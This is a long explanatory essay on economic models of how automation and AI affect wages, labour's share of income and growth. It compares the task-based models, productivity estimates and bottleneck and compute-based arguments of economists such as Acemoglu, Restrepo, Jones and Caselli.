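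This is a stabilising force, but it begins to operate only after workers become relatively cheap, and the argument does not determine how many years the recovery takes. Acemoglu and Restrepo state that new tasks need not appear as fast as automation removes old ones, so the force may not be strong enough.

Several things could upset the balance between automation and new work. Inventing useful new work might become harder while automating old work becomes easier. Machines might get cheaper so fast that labour never becomes relatively cheap, however far wages fall. If minimum wages or pay agreements stop wages from falling with labour's value, research teams have less reason to switch from automating old work to inventing new work. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that workers may lack the skills that new technologies require, and that firms may automate too quickly at the expense of other kinds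 of innovation.

The balance also fails, as Nakamura and Zeira's result does, if AI learns to do the new tasks too. If software could provide the new service for $40, the research team would gain $60 by inventing it, far more than before, but people would do none of the work.

### What the evidence on new tasks supports

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) built a database of new American job titles covering eight decades and linked it to census records and patents. About three-fifths of employment in 2018 was in job specialties introduced since 1940, according to Microeconomic Insights' summary of the research, *The race between automation and new work*.

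That figure measures how much new work appeared, but not whether it made up for the work that machines took over. A job with a new title can consist mostly of old tasks, and new specialties can draw people out of old ones without raising total employment. Acemoglu and colleagues report a more telling finding from Autor's team, that employment also grew in the occupations where new tasks appeared.

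Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, try to measure both displacement and the creation of new tasks from industry data. In the wage-bill formula with σ equal to one, an industry's labour share is the share of its tasks that people do, so a falling labour share suggests displacement and a rising one suggests new tasks.

Between 1947 and 1987, the American wage bill per person grew by 2.5% a year, mainly because productivity grew strongly. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* reports that displacement took place throughout this period, but new tasks offset all of it. Over the next three decades, displacement accelerated, especially in manufacturing, while the creation of new tasks weakened and productivity grew more slowly. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment to these three changes.

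The two periods fit the theory well, but the measurement is indirect. An industry's labour share can fall for reasons other than automation. For example, Acemoglu and colleagues point out that when a company moves smartphone assembly from the United States to Vietnam, the effect on American workers is the same as if robots had taken over. The labour share also measures only the net change within an industry. A flat share could mean that machines took over many tasks while as many new ones appeared, or that very little changed. Still, the later period is a reason not to assume that balance always returns, because the stabilising force had thirty years to work and did not restore the earlier pattern.

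Acemoglu and colleagues come closest to linking tasks to jobs. They divide American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born abroad, and compare how the groups fared between 1980 and 2016.

| Change in a group's tasks | Relative wage | Hours worked per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lost to automation | −12% | −8.2% |
| 10% added by new tasks | +8.5% | +26% |

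Hours worked respond strongly, both up and down, so a model in which automation affects only pay leaves out much of what happened. Together, automation and new tasks account for 53% to 68% of the differences between groups in employment changes and 67% to 84% of the differences in wage changes.

These estimates compare groups with one another, however. If automation made the whole economy more productive and raised every group's pay by 5%, the estimates would not include that gain. They therefore cannot show whether automation raised or lowered the national employment rate.

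The large effect of new tasks on hours is also somewhat uncertain. When automation lowers a group's pay by 1%, its hours fall by about 0.7%, but when new tasks raise pay by 1%, hours rise by about 3%. A single labour-supply curve could not produce both responses. Perhaps new tasks tend to appear in occupations that are already growing for other reasons, in which case the 26% would overstate the effect of the new tasks themselves.

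### Guessing how much AI will save

Since so much depends on the cost saving, a forecast needs a figure for it, and nobody can observe the saving on tasks that AI has yet to take over. Economists estimate the effect on the whole economy with a shortcut called Hulten's theorem, which the example with 30% savings already used. In a competitive economy, a small improvement in one task raises total output by the saving on that task multiplied by the task's share of GDP. Acemoglu applies it to AI:

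productivity gain = average cost saving × GDP share of the tasks affected

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output the economy gets from a given amount of capital and labour. The formula holds whether AI replaces people or helps them.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula and get a gain ten times as large. Both calculations multiply four numbers, which the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets side by side:

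| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth handing to AI | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 10 |

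No input differs by more than a factor of three, but all four differences go in the same direction and multiply to a factor of ten. Aghion and Bunel hardly disagree with Acemoglu on the last input, since they give 57% as his own figure.

Nearly half of the gap comes from the first row. The lower figure is from a study that assessed whether a language model could greatly reduce the time each task in a job takes. The higher figure is from a study of the abilities that jobs require, which found exposure of about 60% in the United States and 68% in the United Kingdom. That study measured the share of tasks rather than the share of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume the two are similar.

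The second row is based on research into computer vision, which found that at current costs American firms would profit from using AI in only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu applies this share to AI as a whole for ten years. Aghion and Bunel object that costs will fall. If they fall by 22% a year, as computing costs recently had, about half of the tasks become profitable within ten years, and if they halve every year, about 80% do. I find this objection persuasive. Changing only this input from 23% to 50% would raise Acemoglu's ten-year gain from 0.66% to about 1.4%.

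Both calculations base their estimate of the cost saving on the same few experiments from 2023. AI raised the productivity of programmers by 56% in one experiment and that of analysts by 40% in another. Customer service staff became 14% more productive in the first month and about 25% later. Acemoglu leaves out the programmers because their task was so narrow, and averages 40% and 14% to get 27%. Aghion and Bunel include the programmers and use the later figure for customer service, which gives an average of 40%.

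Acemoglu doubts that savings like these would extend to the rest of the economy. The experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn because they have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome. He contrasts them with hard tasks, where people cannot gain expertise just by watching others. This is a reason to doubt Aghion and Bunel's main estimate, which combines the widest measure of exposure with savings from tasks that suited AI especially well. But the experiments tested AI tools from 2023 or earlier, so the lower figures are more likely to be out of date than the higher ones.

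Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. As a check, they compare AI with earlier technologies. AI would add 1.3 points a year if it matched electrification in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it matched the American computer boom of the late 1990s. These comparisons support a figure well above Acemoglu's only if one already assumes that AI belongs in the same class as electricity.

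Both calculations leave out the possibility that AI could speed up research and lead to further inventions, which may be its largest benefit. Acemoglu excludes these gains because they may not arrive within ten years. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, replies that if many of the gains arrive in years 10 to 15, Acemoglu's estimate is misleading even if literally correct. Aghion and Bunel accept that their own figure could be too low because it omits these gains. They also think it could be too high, because a few large firms control the data and computing power that AI requires and could keep new competitors out.

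More recent estimates have not narrowed the range. The MIT Stone Center also lists three scenarios that Anton Korinek and colleagues published in 2026, with gains of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year up to 2030. In the most extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks and firms use it in 60% of the cases where it could help.

A larger productivity gain is not necessarily better for workers, because the formula gives the same gain whether AI replaces people or helps them. AI affects 4.6% of the economy's tasks (20% × 23%) in Acemoglu's calculation and 30% in Aghion and Bunel's. Suppose that σ is one, capital is fixed, and the affected tasks use as much labour as the average task. If AI takes over all of these tasks completely, the wage bill falls by about 4% with Acemoglu's inputs and by about 25% with Aghion and Bunel's, even though output grows ten times as much in the second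 case. If AI only makes people more productive at the same tasks, the wage bill rises by the same percentage as output, which is 0.7% with Acemoglu's inputs and 6.8% with Aghion and Bunel's.

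## Tasks only people can do: why scarce human work could hold up wages

The calculation in which AI cuts the wage bill by a quarter sets σ at one. If tasks are gross complements instead (σ below one), spending shifts towards the tasks that are still expensive, as it did towards brake-fitting in the car plant. If people still fit the brakes, their pay rises because robots have made welding cheaper.

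### Spending follows the slowest task

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones, including many services, take up more of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), combine this "cost disease" with automation. In their model, machines do a share β of all tasks and people do the rest. Capital K spreads evenly over the automated tasks and labour L over the others, which gives:

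capital's share ÷ labour's share = [β ÷ (1−β)]^(1/σ) × (K ÷ L)^((σ−1)/σ)

As machines take over more tasks, β rises and income shifts to the machines' owners. But if σ is below one, adding more machines per worker shifts income back to workers, because automated goods become cheaper and customers don't buy enough more of them to offset the lower price.

Suppose σ is 0.5, machines do half of all tasks and workers receive two-thirds of income. Machines then learn to do 60% of tasks.

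| | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 67% |
| Machines do 60% of tasks | 110 | 78 | 47% |
| Machine capacity then grows 2.25 times | 156 | 156 | 67% |

Pay falls by 22% before it rises. The scarcity of human work helps workers only after machine capacity has grown by more than the range of tasks machines do. If that growth came only from buying more machines, the return on each machine would fall by almost a third and savers might stop buying them, so the recovery in pay also depends on better machines.

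Aghion and colleagues describe a path on which the balance lasts while machines take over a constant fraction of people's remaining tasks each year. If σ is 0.5 and the fraction is 1%, wages eventually grow by 2% a year. After 300 years people do only 5% of the tasks they began with, but they can still receive about two-thirds of all income, as in the paper's simulation. This exact balance requires automation to be the only technical progress. If automation outpaces investment by too much, capital's share of income can rise to 100%.

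Farming is the main historical example. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, reports that 80% to 90% of American workers farmed in the 18th century and fewer than 2% do now. Real income per worker has grown about 25-fold since then, and labour still receives roughly two-thirds of national income. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, but a one-pound bag of corn chips costs $4, largely because transport, packaging and shops still need a lot of human work.

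Displaced farm workers could eventually move to factories and offices, where machines could do little of the work, but the move was not always easy. Benjamin Jones recalls the Captain Swing riots of 1830, when English labourers destroyed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. Areas with more alternative jobs had few or no riots. The bottleneck argument is about the value of the remaining work, but a displaced worker benefits only if she can get that work.

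### Weak links in past growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, test the idea on American data. They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links" and set σ at 0.3. Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below one, and in their model σ must be lower still. They also cite computers as evidence. The number of transistors on a chip has grown by a factor of 50 million since the 1970s, but the share of business income that goes to owners of computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. A gross complement's share of spending falls this way when it becomes abundant.

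Their account of productivity growth has two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of progress, has been about −0.1% a year for American private business since 1950. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and capital's share of income averaged 35%. Together, these figures give the economy's actual productivity growth of 1.2% a year. Automation therefore raised productivity mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

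Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if firms had kept improving their machines but never used them for a task that people still did in 1950. At least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The automated tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and further improvements to the machines would then have added very little.

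These figures rest on a weak measurement. Nobody has recorded which tasks American firms automated in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT, whose answers imply that the automated share rose from a third of tasks in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If the true pace was half as fast, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and most of the explanation fails. Jones and Tonetti also changed their estimates between drafts. In January 2026 they put the gap at five points or more across all sectors, but by March they had lowered the minimum to three. The computer share is better evidence for complementarity because it comes from official statistics.

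In the same model, even perfect automation of some tasks adds little to output while weak links remain. Suppose AI does every task that people now do at a computer, at no cost and in unlimited amounts, and that these tasks account for a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, GDP rises by less than a fifth. If physical work and capital each account for another third, and no displaced office worker finds a new job, pay in physical jobs rises by nearly 80% while the country's total wage bill falls by about 11%. If office workers retrained as builders or nurses, the added competition would erase some or all of the pay gain in physical jobs.

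In Jones and Tonetti's model of the future, automation speeds up research, which produces better machines and so more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

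Charles Jones has since presented a faster version in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040 and argues that this is still too slow. It predicts at least 30% by then, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

For workers, the speed matters less than whether any weak links remain. In one version of the model, 3% of tasks can never be automated, and labour's share of income eventually rises to 100%. In another, machines can eventually do every task, and labour's share falls to zero. If the historical pattern continues, growth looks the same in both versions for the next 75 years, so an economist could not use growth figures from the next few decades to tell which future to expect.

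### Inside a job

Jobs are also bundles of tasks, and the same argument applies to each job. Imas explains a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* The model builds on Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the value of a job's output is found by multiplying the qualities of all its tasks, so doing one task badly lowers the value of the others. A worker divides her hours among the tasks, and the quality of each rises in proportion to the time she spends on it.

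Suppose a worker's job has four tasks and she spends ten hours a week on each. A machine can do any of them as well as she does in ten hours.

| Tasks the machine does | Her hours on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 |
| 4 | – | 1 |

Imas calls this the "focus effect". A machine only 42% as good as the worker would still be worth using on the first task, because she could focus on the other three and do them much better. With three tasks automated, the firm would lose three-quarters of its output if it replaced her, so she is worth more than before.

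The weak point is the assumption that people do better work when they have more time for it. Extra time may help a lawyer write a better argument, but doubling the time a cashier has for each customer doesn't make the cashier twice as good. Where extra time adds little, the firm keeps quality the same and employs fewer people.

Higher productivity also reduces employment if customers buy little more of the product when its price falls. Suppose each worker produces twice as much and the price halves. If a 1% fall in price raises sales by 2%, sales quadruple and the number of jobs doubles. If it raises sales by only 0.5%, jobs fall by 29%. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but Charles Jones notes that their number and pay have risen so far. Reading scans is only part of their work. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers,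 because AI can take over the whole job.

Firms also have the strongest reason to automate the last task in a job. In Imas's example, a $10 million investment to automate one task out of twenty leaves the worker on the payroll, while the same investment to automate the only task left saves the firm the entire wage. Imas therefore worries more about the roughly three million Americans who drive trucks than about management consultants, although consultants rank higher on measures of exposure to AI. A reader's comment on the essay adds that O-ring jobs could end abruptly, with no earlier fall in pay to warn workers, because pay rises with each automated task until machines can do the last one.

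The O-ring model treats each task as a separate decision. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) instead models work as a sequence of steps, in which AI can pass its output straight to the next step and a person checks only the final result. Its example is a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it.

Suppose fetching the data takes her 15 minutes, and checking anything the AI produces takes 20. If AI fetches the data correctly 90% of the time and she must check each attempt until one is right, that step takes her 22 minutes on average, so she does it herself. But suppose AI already does the analysis and the draft, and gets both right 80% of the time. She then spends 25 minutes on average checking drafts. If AI also fetches the data, it gets all three steps right 72% of the time, and her average checking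 time rises to 28 minutes. She spends three more minutes checking but saves 15 minutes of fetching, so she hands the fetching to AI, even though she would do it faster herself if it were a separate task.

People can thus lose work at which they have an advantage because it sits between two steps that AI does well. They are more likely to keep steps that are scattered among other human work. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a teacher, who can use AI to prepare a lecture in one block, whereas in tutoring, preparation alternates with questions from the student. Chains also make higher pay for the remaining work less likely, since a firm may need only one less-skilled person to check the result.

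Demirer and colleagues find three patterns consistent with this in data on American occupations and on the use of Anthropic's AI models. Steps done by AI tend to be consecutive. AI does fewer of the steps it is suited to in occupations where those steps are scattered. It is also more likely to do a given kind of step in occupations where it does the neighbouring steps. However, a GPT model generated the order of the steps in each occupation, so the evidence depends on how well that order matches the way people work.

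### When buyers want a person

Some work might stay human even if machines could do it perfectly, because customers are paying for a person. In a task model, machines have zero productivity at such work by definition, and it can become a bottleneck like any other task that only people can do.

In *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) separates lasting reasons for human work from temporary ones. The lasting reasons include authentic human connection, human identity in sport and the arts, religious practice and the oversight of AI. The temporary ones include trust in human providers, the belief that people are better at the work, and legal requirements. A patient who prefers a human doctor because she thinks the doctor makes fewer mistakes may change her mind when the evidence changes, but someone who wants a priest to hear his confession probably will not.

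How much the demand for human providers would support wages depends on how much people spend on them. If machines did everything else and customers spent 10% of national income on human providers, the labour share would be 10%. Total income would then have to grow almost sevenfold for the wage bill to match today's. Employment could still be low if the spending went mostly to sport and music, where a few stars can serve millions of customers, rather than to care, where each worker can look after only a few people at a time. Fewer customers will also insist on a human provider as the price gap widens, for example if machines make coffee for 50 cents and rising wages push a human barista's cup to $10. The argument is plausible for some services, but without measurements of what buyers would pay, nobody can say whether this demand would keep 5% or 50% of adults in work.

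### What happens when the last task goes

All of these arguments require an essential task that machines cannot do or that buyers will not accept from them. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) shows that the result reverses completely without one. It models a task with two complementary steps, the first of which machines can do as a perfect substitute for people. Only people can do the second step under partial automation, while machines can do both under full automation.

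In a simple version, both steps have equal weight, σ is 0.5 and one machine does as much as one worker. Output and the wage both equal one without machines.

| Machines per worker | Output, partial | Wage, partial | Output, full | Wage, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 10 | 1 |
| 99 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 100 | 1 |

With partial automation, people still do the second step and become the bottleneck. The wage approaches four and labour's share of income approaches 100%, but the economy stops growing. With full automation, output grows without limit and the wage stays at one. If machines become able to do the second step when there are nine machines per worker, output immediately almost triples, the wage falls by 69% and labour's share drops from 90% to 10%. The wage falls further if the bottleneck has lasted longer.

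The wage can still rise under full automation if machines are good but imperfect substitutes within each step, although labour's share shrinks towards zero.

Growiec also lets people choose how much to work. Suppose a household has 100 hours a week to divide between work and leisure, and would work 60 of them if it lived on wages alone. If machines do the work of 50 human hours, the household works 44 hours under partial automation and 40 under full automation. If machines do the work of 150 human hours, it works 53 hours under partial automation and none under full automation.

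Growiec calls the second outcome technological unemployment, but in his model the household receives all the income from the machines. It stops working because it is rich and its wage is small by comparison. With the same preferences, a household that owned no machines would keep working 60 hours at the old wage. Full automation therefore lowers the employment rate in this model only if the income from machines reaches the people who would otherwise work.

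Complementarity might even speed up full automation. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), work produces data, and firms use the data to train machines to do the same work. If tasks are strong complements, the economy has to keep doing the hard tasks as it expands the easy ones, which generates the data needed to automate the hard tasks. Wages rise at first and then stagnate, because the data from people's work trains the machines that replace them. If tasks substitute for each other easily enough and data from one task does not help with others, capital and data accumulate in a few tasks, automation stays partial and wages grow without limit.

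So a low σ protects workers when the set of machines is fixed, but can harm them once machines learn from their work. Farboodi and colleagues also find that if the capital stock is fixed, the last stretch of automation is slow, and people keep a long tail of tasks because they do them more cheaply. The result is purely theoretical and assumes that every kind of work produces data that a machine can learn from.

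### Is there a most complex task?

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model both sides of the disagreement about the last task in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that growing computing power lets machines do ever more complex ones. If complexity has no upper limit and enough tasks are highly complex, people always have work and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it, and wages rise for a while before collapsing. The collapse can come before machines can do every task, because automation can outpace the growth of capital. Korinek and Suh compare a business-as-usual scenario without a limit to two scenarios in which AGI arrives, one after about 20 years and the other after five.

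The limit matters so much because computing power grows exponentially. Korinek reports that the computing power used to train leading AI models grows more than fourfold a year, while better algorithms add a factor of 2.5, for a combined tenfold increase. If the most complex human task needs a million times the effective computing power of the most complex task AI can do today, machines will be able to do it in six years at that pace. If task complexity has no limit, and each tenfold increase lets machines take over a tenth of the tasks that people still do, people will keep 12% of today's tasks after 20 years and will always keep some. This is the constant-fraction path of Aghion and colleagues, although capital might not grow fast enough to keep up with automation at 10% a year.

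The human brain is finite, which suggests a limit to how complex a task one person can do. But a task can also stay human because machines are too expensive, because the law requires a person or because customers want one, and more computing power does not remove all of those barriers. Restrepo makes a related distinction between tasks that are essential for economic growth and tasks that are not.

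### The tasks that remain

Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people seem likely to keep for several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. None of these is the kind of desk work that economists once thought safe. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5 outperformed every human on the company's two-hour coding exam, and Jones suggests that AI agents could automate most coding within a decade. In the essay version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he argues that people must still decide which hypothesis to test, but AI already does part of that too.

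Physical work is changing more slowly. Driverless trucks carry freight on a limited set of routes, and Imas reports that some firms abroad run warehouses around the clock with very few people. But Charles Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles, and a highway or a warehouse is far more predictable than the inside of an old house. For some years, the best-protected tasks may therefore be manual work in unpredictable places and care that requires someone to be present. Wages would rise first in those jobs, and a displaced programmer would gain only by retraining as an electrician or a nurse.

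That protection also weakens as robots improve. Once a robot can rewire a house safely, few owners will pay extra for a human electrician. Families may still want a person to sit with a frightened parent or run a kindergarten class, and spectators will probably still pay to watch people play. The case for high wages therefore comes to depend less on what machines cannot do and more on what people refuse to buy from them, and there is much less evidence for such refusals.

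## Growing capital and costly computing: why wages could survive full automation

Economists have made two arguments for how wages could survive once machines can do every task, even without demand for human providers. In the first, people have to save before firms can build machines, and the capital stock grows until workers receive the gains from automation. The second relies on the fact that a computer busy with one job cannot do another at the same time. A worker keeps a positive wage because replacing her would use up computing capacity that has other valuable uses.

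### Cheap capital and the average wage

Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, generalise the result that Acemoglu and Restrepo rely on: automation cannot lower the average wage if firms can get more capital at an unchanged return.

In the simplest case, people consume the same good that firms use as machinery. Suppose $100 of output takes two hours of labour at $30 an hour and $40 of machine rent. An invention lets firms make the same output with one hour of labour and $60 of machine rent. At the old wage this costs $90, so firms that use the invention make a profit, expand and compete for workers. They can rent as many machines as they like at the old price, but the number of workers is fixed. The wage therefore rises until the profit disappears, at $40 an hour. Labour's share of costs falls from 60% to 40%, but each worker earns a third more.

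The proof in Caselli and Manning's working paper of the same name (2017) follows the same reasoning as Acemoglu's: if the cost of a machine does not change, the whole gain in output must go to workers. Firms may then add machines, but each new machine earns only what it adds to output, so adding it does not reduce workers' income.

According to Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), the economist Herbert Simon published a simple version of the argument in 1965. He also gave its main exception, which is that if new methods need much more capital, interest rates may rise sharply and real wages may fall. In the example above, the invention needs three times as much machinery for each hour of labour. While savers are still building up that stock, some firms use the new method and others the old one. During this period, machine rent is 25% higher and the wage is only $25.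 Caselli and Manning compare economies that have finished adjusting, so their theorem does not rule out a fall in wages during the adjustment.

It also needs constant returns to scale, which in practice means that labour is the only input in fixed supply. If robots needed a scarce rare earth, mine owners rather than workers could collect the gains. Markets must be competitive, or at least firms' profit margins must not rise as technology improves. Rich and poor households must divide their spending the same way, so that price changes affect them equally.

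A machine that becomes more expensive to buy also costs more per year, even if the interest rate stays the same. Caselli and Manning construct a case in which one group of workers makes machines and another makes consumer goods. An invention makes machines far more useful for producing consumer goods but no easier to build, so machine prices rise and the average wage can fall. The theorem therefore requires that machines do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data show them becoming cheaper, which supports the condition so far.

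Caselli and Manning also prove that at least one group of workers must gain, even if machines become more expensive. Other groups can lose, possibly including most workers, and employers may not want some of them at any wage. In the proof, people without work count as earning nothing, so the average wage can rise while the employment rate falls. Everyone gains if people can switch occupations so easily that relative pay never changes. Caselli and Manning consider this a fair approximation, because employment in different occupations has changed enormously over time while relative wages have changed only modestly. But switching is much easier for a student choosing a career than for a 50-year-old welder.

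The theorem does not really cover robots that can do everything a person can. Such robots could build more robots, so labour would no longer be in fixed supply. Caselli and Manning reason that wages and prices would then both fall to zero, in an economy of total abundance, but they accept that their method is poorly suited to this case.

### When savers need a higher return

Caselli and Manning see no clear reason for new technology to change the interest rate. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, supply one. Textbook growth models treat savers as a single family that lives forever and will save any amount at a given return. Moll and colleagues instead assume that households now and then lose their whole fortune, for example because a business fails or an owner dies without passing it on. They then have to start again from their wages, and they rebuild their wealth only if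 the return is high enough. In the long run:

return on wealth = ρ + p · s · (capital's share of income, after depreciation)

Here ρ is the rate at which households discount the future, p is the rate at which they lose their fortunes and s measures how much they dislike postponing consumption. Automation raises capital's share and therefore the return, unless p is zero. In that case the return never changes and Caselli and Manning's result holds.

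The gain from automation is then split between workers and owners:

productivity gain = labour share × % rise in average wage + capital share × % rise in rental price of capital

In the paper's example, automation raises productivity by 2.5% and capital initially receives 34.5% of income. If the rental price of capital stayed the same, the average wage would rise by about 3.8%. If the rental price rose by about 7%, workers would gain nothing. A 10% rise, or roughly one percentage point on the return on capital, would lower the average wage by more than 1%.

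Moll and colleagues simulate automation that matches the rise in capital's share of American income from 34.5% in 1980 to 43% in 2014, assuming that automating a task cuts its cost by 30%. Output rises by 11%, and the return on wealth rises from 6.5% to 7.2%. The average wage is 3% lower in 2020 and still 1% lower in the long run, even though the supply of capital responds strongly to the return. It grows by about 50% for each percentage-point increase, so the elasticity of capital supply, ε, is roughly five. A small rise in the return is enough to cancel the workers' gain because productivity rises so little. If productivity had risen by 5%, the average wage would have increased even with a 10% rise in the rental price.

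Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, while interest rates on government bonds have fallen. This fits their model, but other economists attribute the growing gap between the two returns to rising market power or strong demand for safe assets. The estimate casts doubt on the assumption of a constant return, but it does not show how much of the rise came from automation.

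### When computers can do all work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models the case that Caselli and Manning leave aside. He defines artificial general intelligence as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, the total computing capacity available to run AI systems. For physical work, compute also includes the energy that machines need. The amount of each kind of work that gets done is:

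work done = people's work + compute used ÷ α

Here α is the compute needed to match one unit of a person's work, and it may be very large. Restrepo concedes that a therapist's human touch may be hard to copy, but argues that an AI therapist that knew its patient perfectly and was available at any hour could make up for this, though it would take a lot of compute. He also assumes that total compute keeps growing without limit.

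Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. If the amount of it stays fixed, either output stops growing or the value of one more unit of the work rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while output grows forever and the price of the work stays below some limit. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

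This definition of a bottleneck is broad. Under the CES formula, every task is a bottleneck at any finite σ, even if the tasks are gross substitutes, because the value of a fixed task keeps rising as the others expand.

In the model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated. If an essential task were done only by people, its price would rise as the rest of the economy grew, until using compute for it became worthwhile. The scarcity of human work therefore supports wages only until AI can do that work at some finite cost.

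### Why output becomes a sum

Suppose a car needs one unit of welding and one unit of brake-fitting, and neither can replace the other. Welding takes one unit of compute and brake-fitting takes three. A car made entirely by machines therefore takes four units of compute, so 400 units make 100 cars.

Now add 20 workers, each of whom can do one unit of either task. They should fit brakes, because each of them then frees three units of compute instead of one. Three units are enough for three-quarters of a car, so:

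cars = (400 + 3 × 20) ÷ 4 = 115

Compute and labour simply add up, although the two tasks are perfect complements. When a person fits brakes, the economy can move the freed compute to whatever combination of tasks it needs. Restrepo proves that this works for any production function with constant returns, once compute is in use for every task:

Y = A · (Q + compute needed to replace all workers)

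Q is total compute, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. In the example, A is a quarter of a car.

The same calculation gives the wage. A worker adds three-quarters of a car, and no firm will pay her more than that, because the three units of compute that could replace her cost exactly that much. The robot-cost ceiling still applies, but the price of compute now depends on what that compute could produce elsewhere. Wages keep falling in Hanson's model because computer prices keep falling, whereas in Restrepo's the price of compute settles at A, so the wage settles too.

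Supplementary work can still be done only by people, but they earn less than the cost of the compute that could replace them. If their wages rose above that cost, firms would automate the work.

### How small labour's share could become

Restrepo measures "human compute" as the total compute needed to replace every worker. Labour's share of income cannot exceed human compute divided by the sum of human and machine compute. In the car example, the limit is 60 ÷ 460, or 13%. If machine compute is 99 times human compute, workers receive at most 1% of income.

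Estimates in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) give a rough idea of how soon that could happen. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, a capacity that had doubled about every ten months over six years. At the same pace, capacity would reach 99 times the world's eight billion people in about 14 years. If replacing a person takes 1,000 times as much compute, the top of Restrepo's range for the brain, reaching that level would take about 22 years. The pace may not last, and replacing a person's work could take much more or less compute than imitating a brain.

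Wages can be high and rising even if labor's share of income is tiny. In an extension of the model, AI also does scientific research, so technology improves as compute grows. Each unit of compute then produces more every year, and so does a worker, because a worker's value is fixed in units of compute. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that technology grows about a third as fast as research effort. With that estimate, Restrepo's equations imply that if compute grew by 30% a year, wages would grow by 10% a year and output by 40%.

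### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot end up below their level before AI. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced everything there as people did before. With constant returns, they would produce 1% of the old economy's output. The rest of the economy would lose the output they now add, which in a competitive market equals their pay. If current pay were lower than pay before AI, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so total wages must be at least as high as before.

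In the car example, two workers without compute make one car, so each earns half a car. With AI in every task, each earns three-quarters of a car.

The proof fails if workers need something scarce that AI also uses. Suppose a farmer on one hectare produces 10 tonnes of grain, keeps six as pay and gives four to the landowner. If data centres and their power plants push the rent to nine tonnes, a farmer in the zone keeps only one, and wages everywhere can fall that far. Restrepo points out that the total of wages and land rents still cannot fall. A farmer who owns the land is therefore no worse off, but a tenant loses most of her income. Restrepo expects the problem to be limited because AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

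The effect of full automation on wages depends as much on the starting point as on land. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute, whereas Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to his paper, ask what happens to workers who start from today's partial automation. They think these workers are much less certain to benefit. In the car example, suppose compute is plentiful but can only weld. The 20 workers all fit brakes, make 20 cars and earn one car each, because they are the bottleneck. Once AI can fit brakes too, output jumps to 115 cars and pay drops to three-quarters of a car, which is still more than workers would earn without computers.

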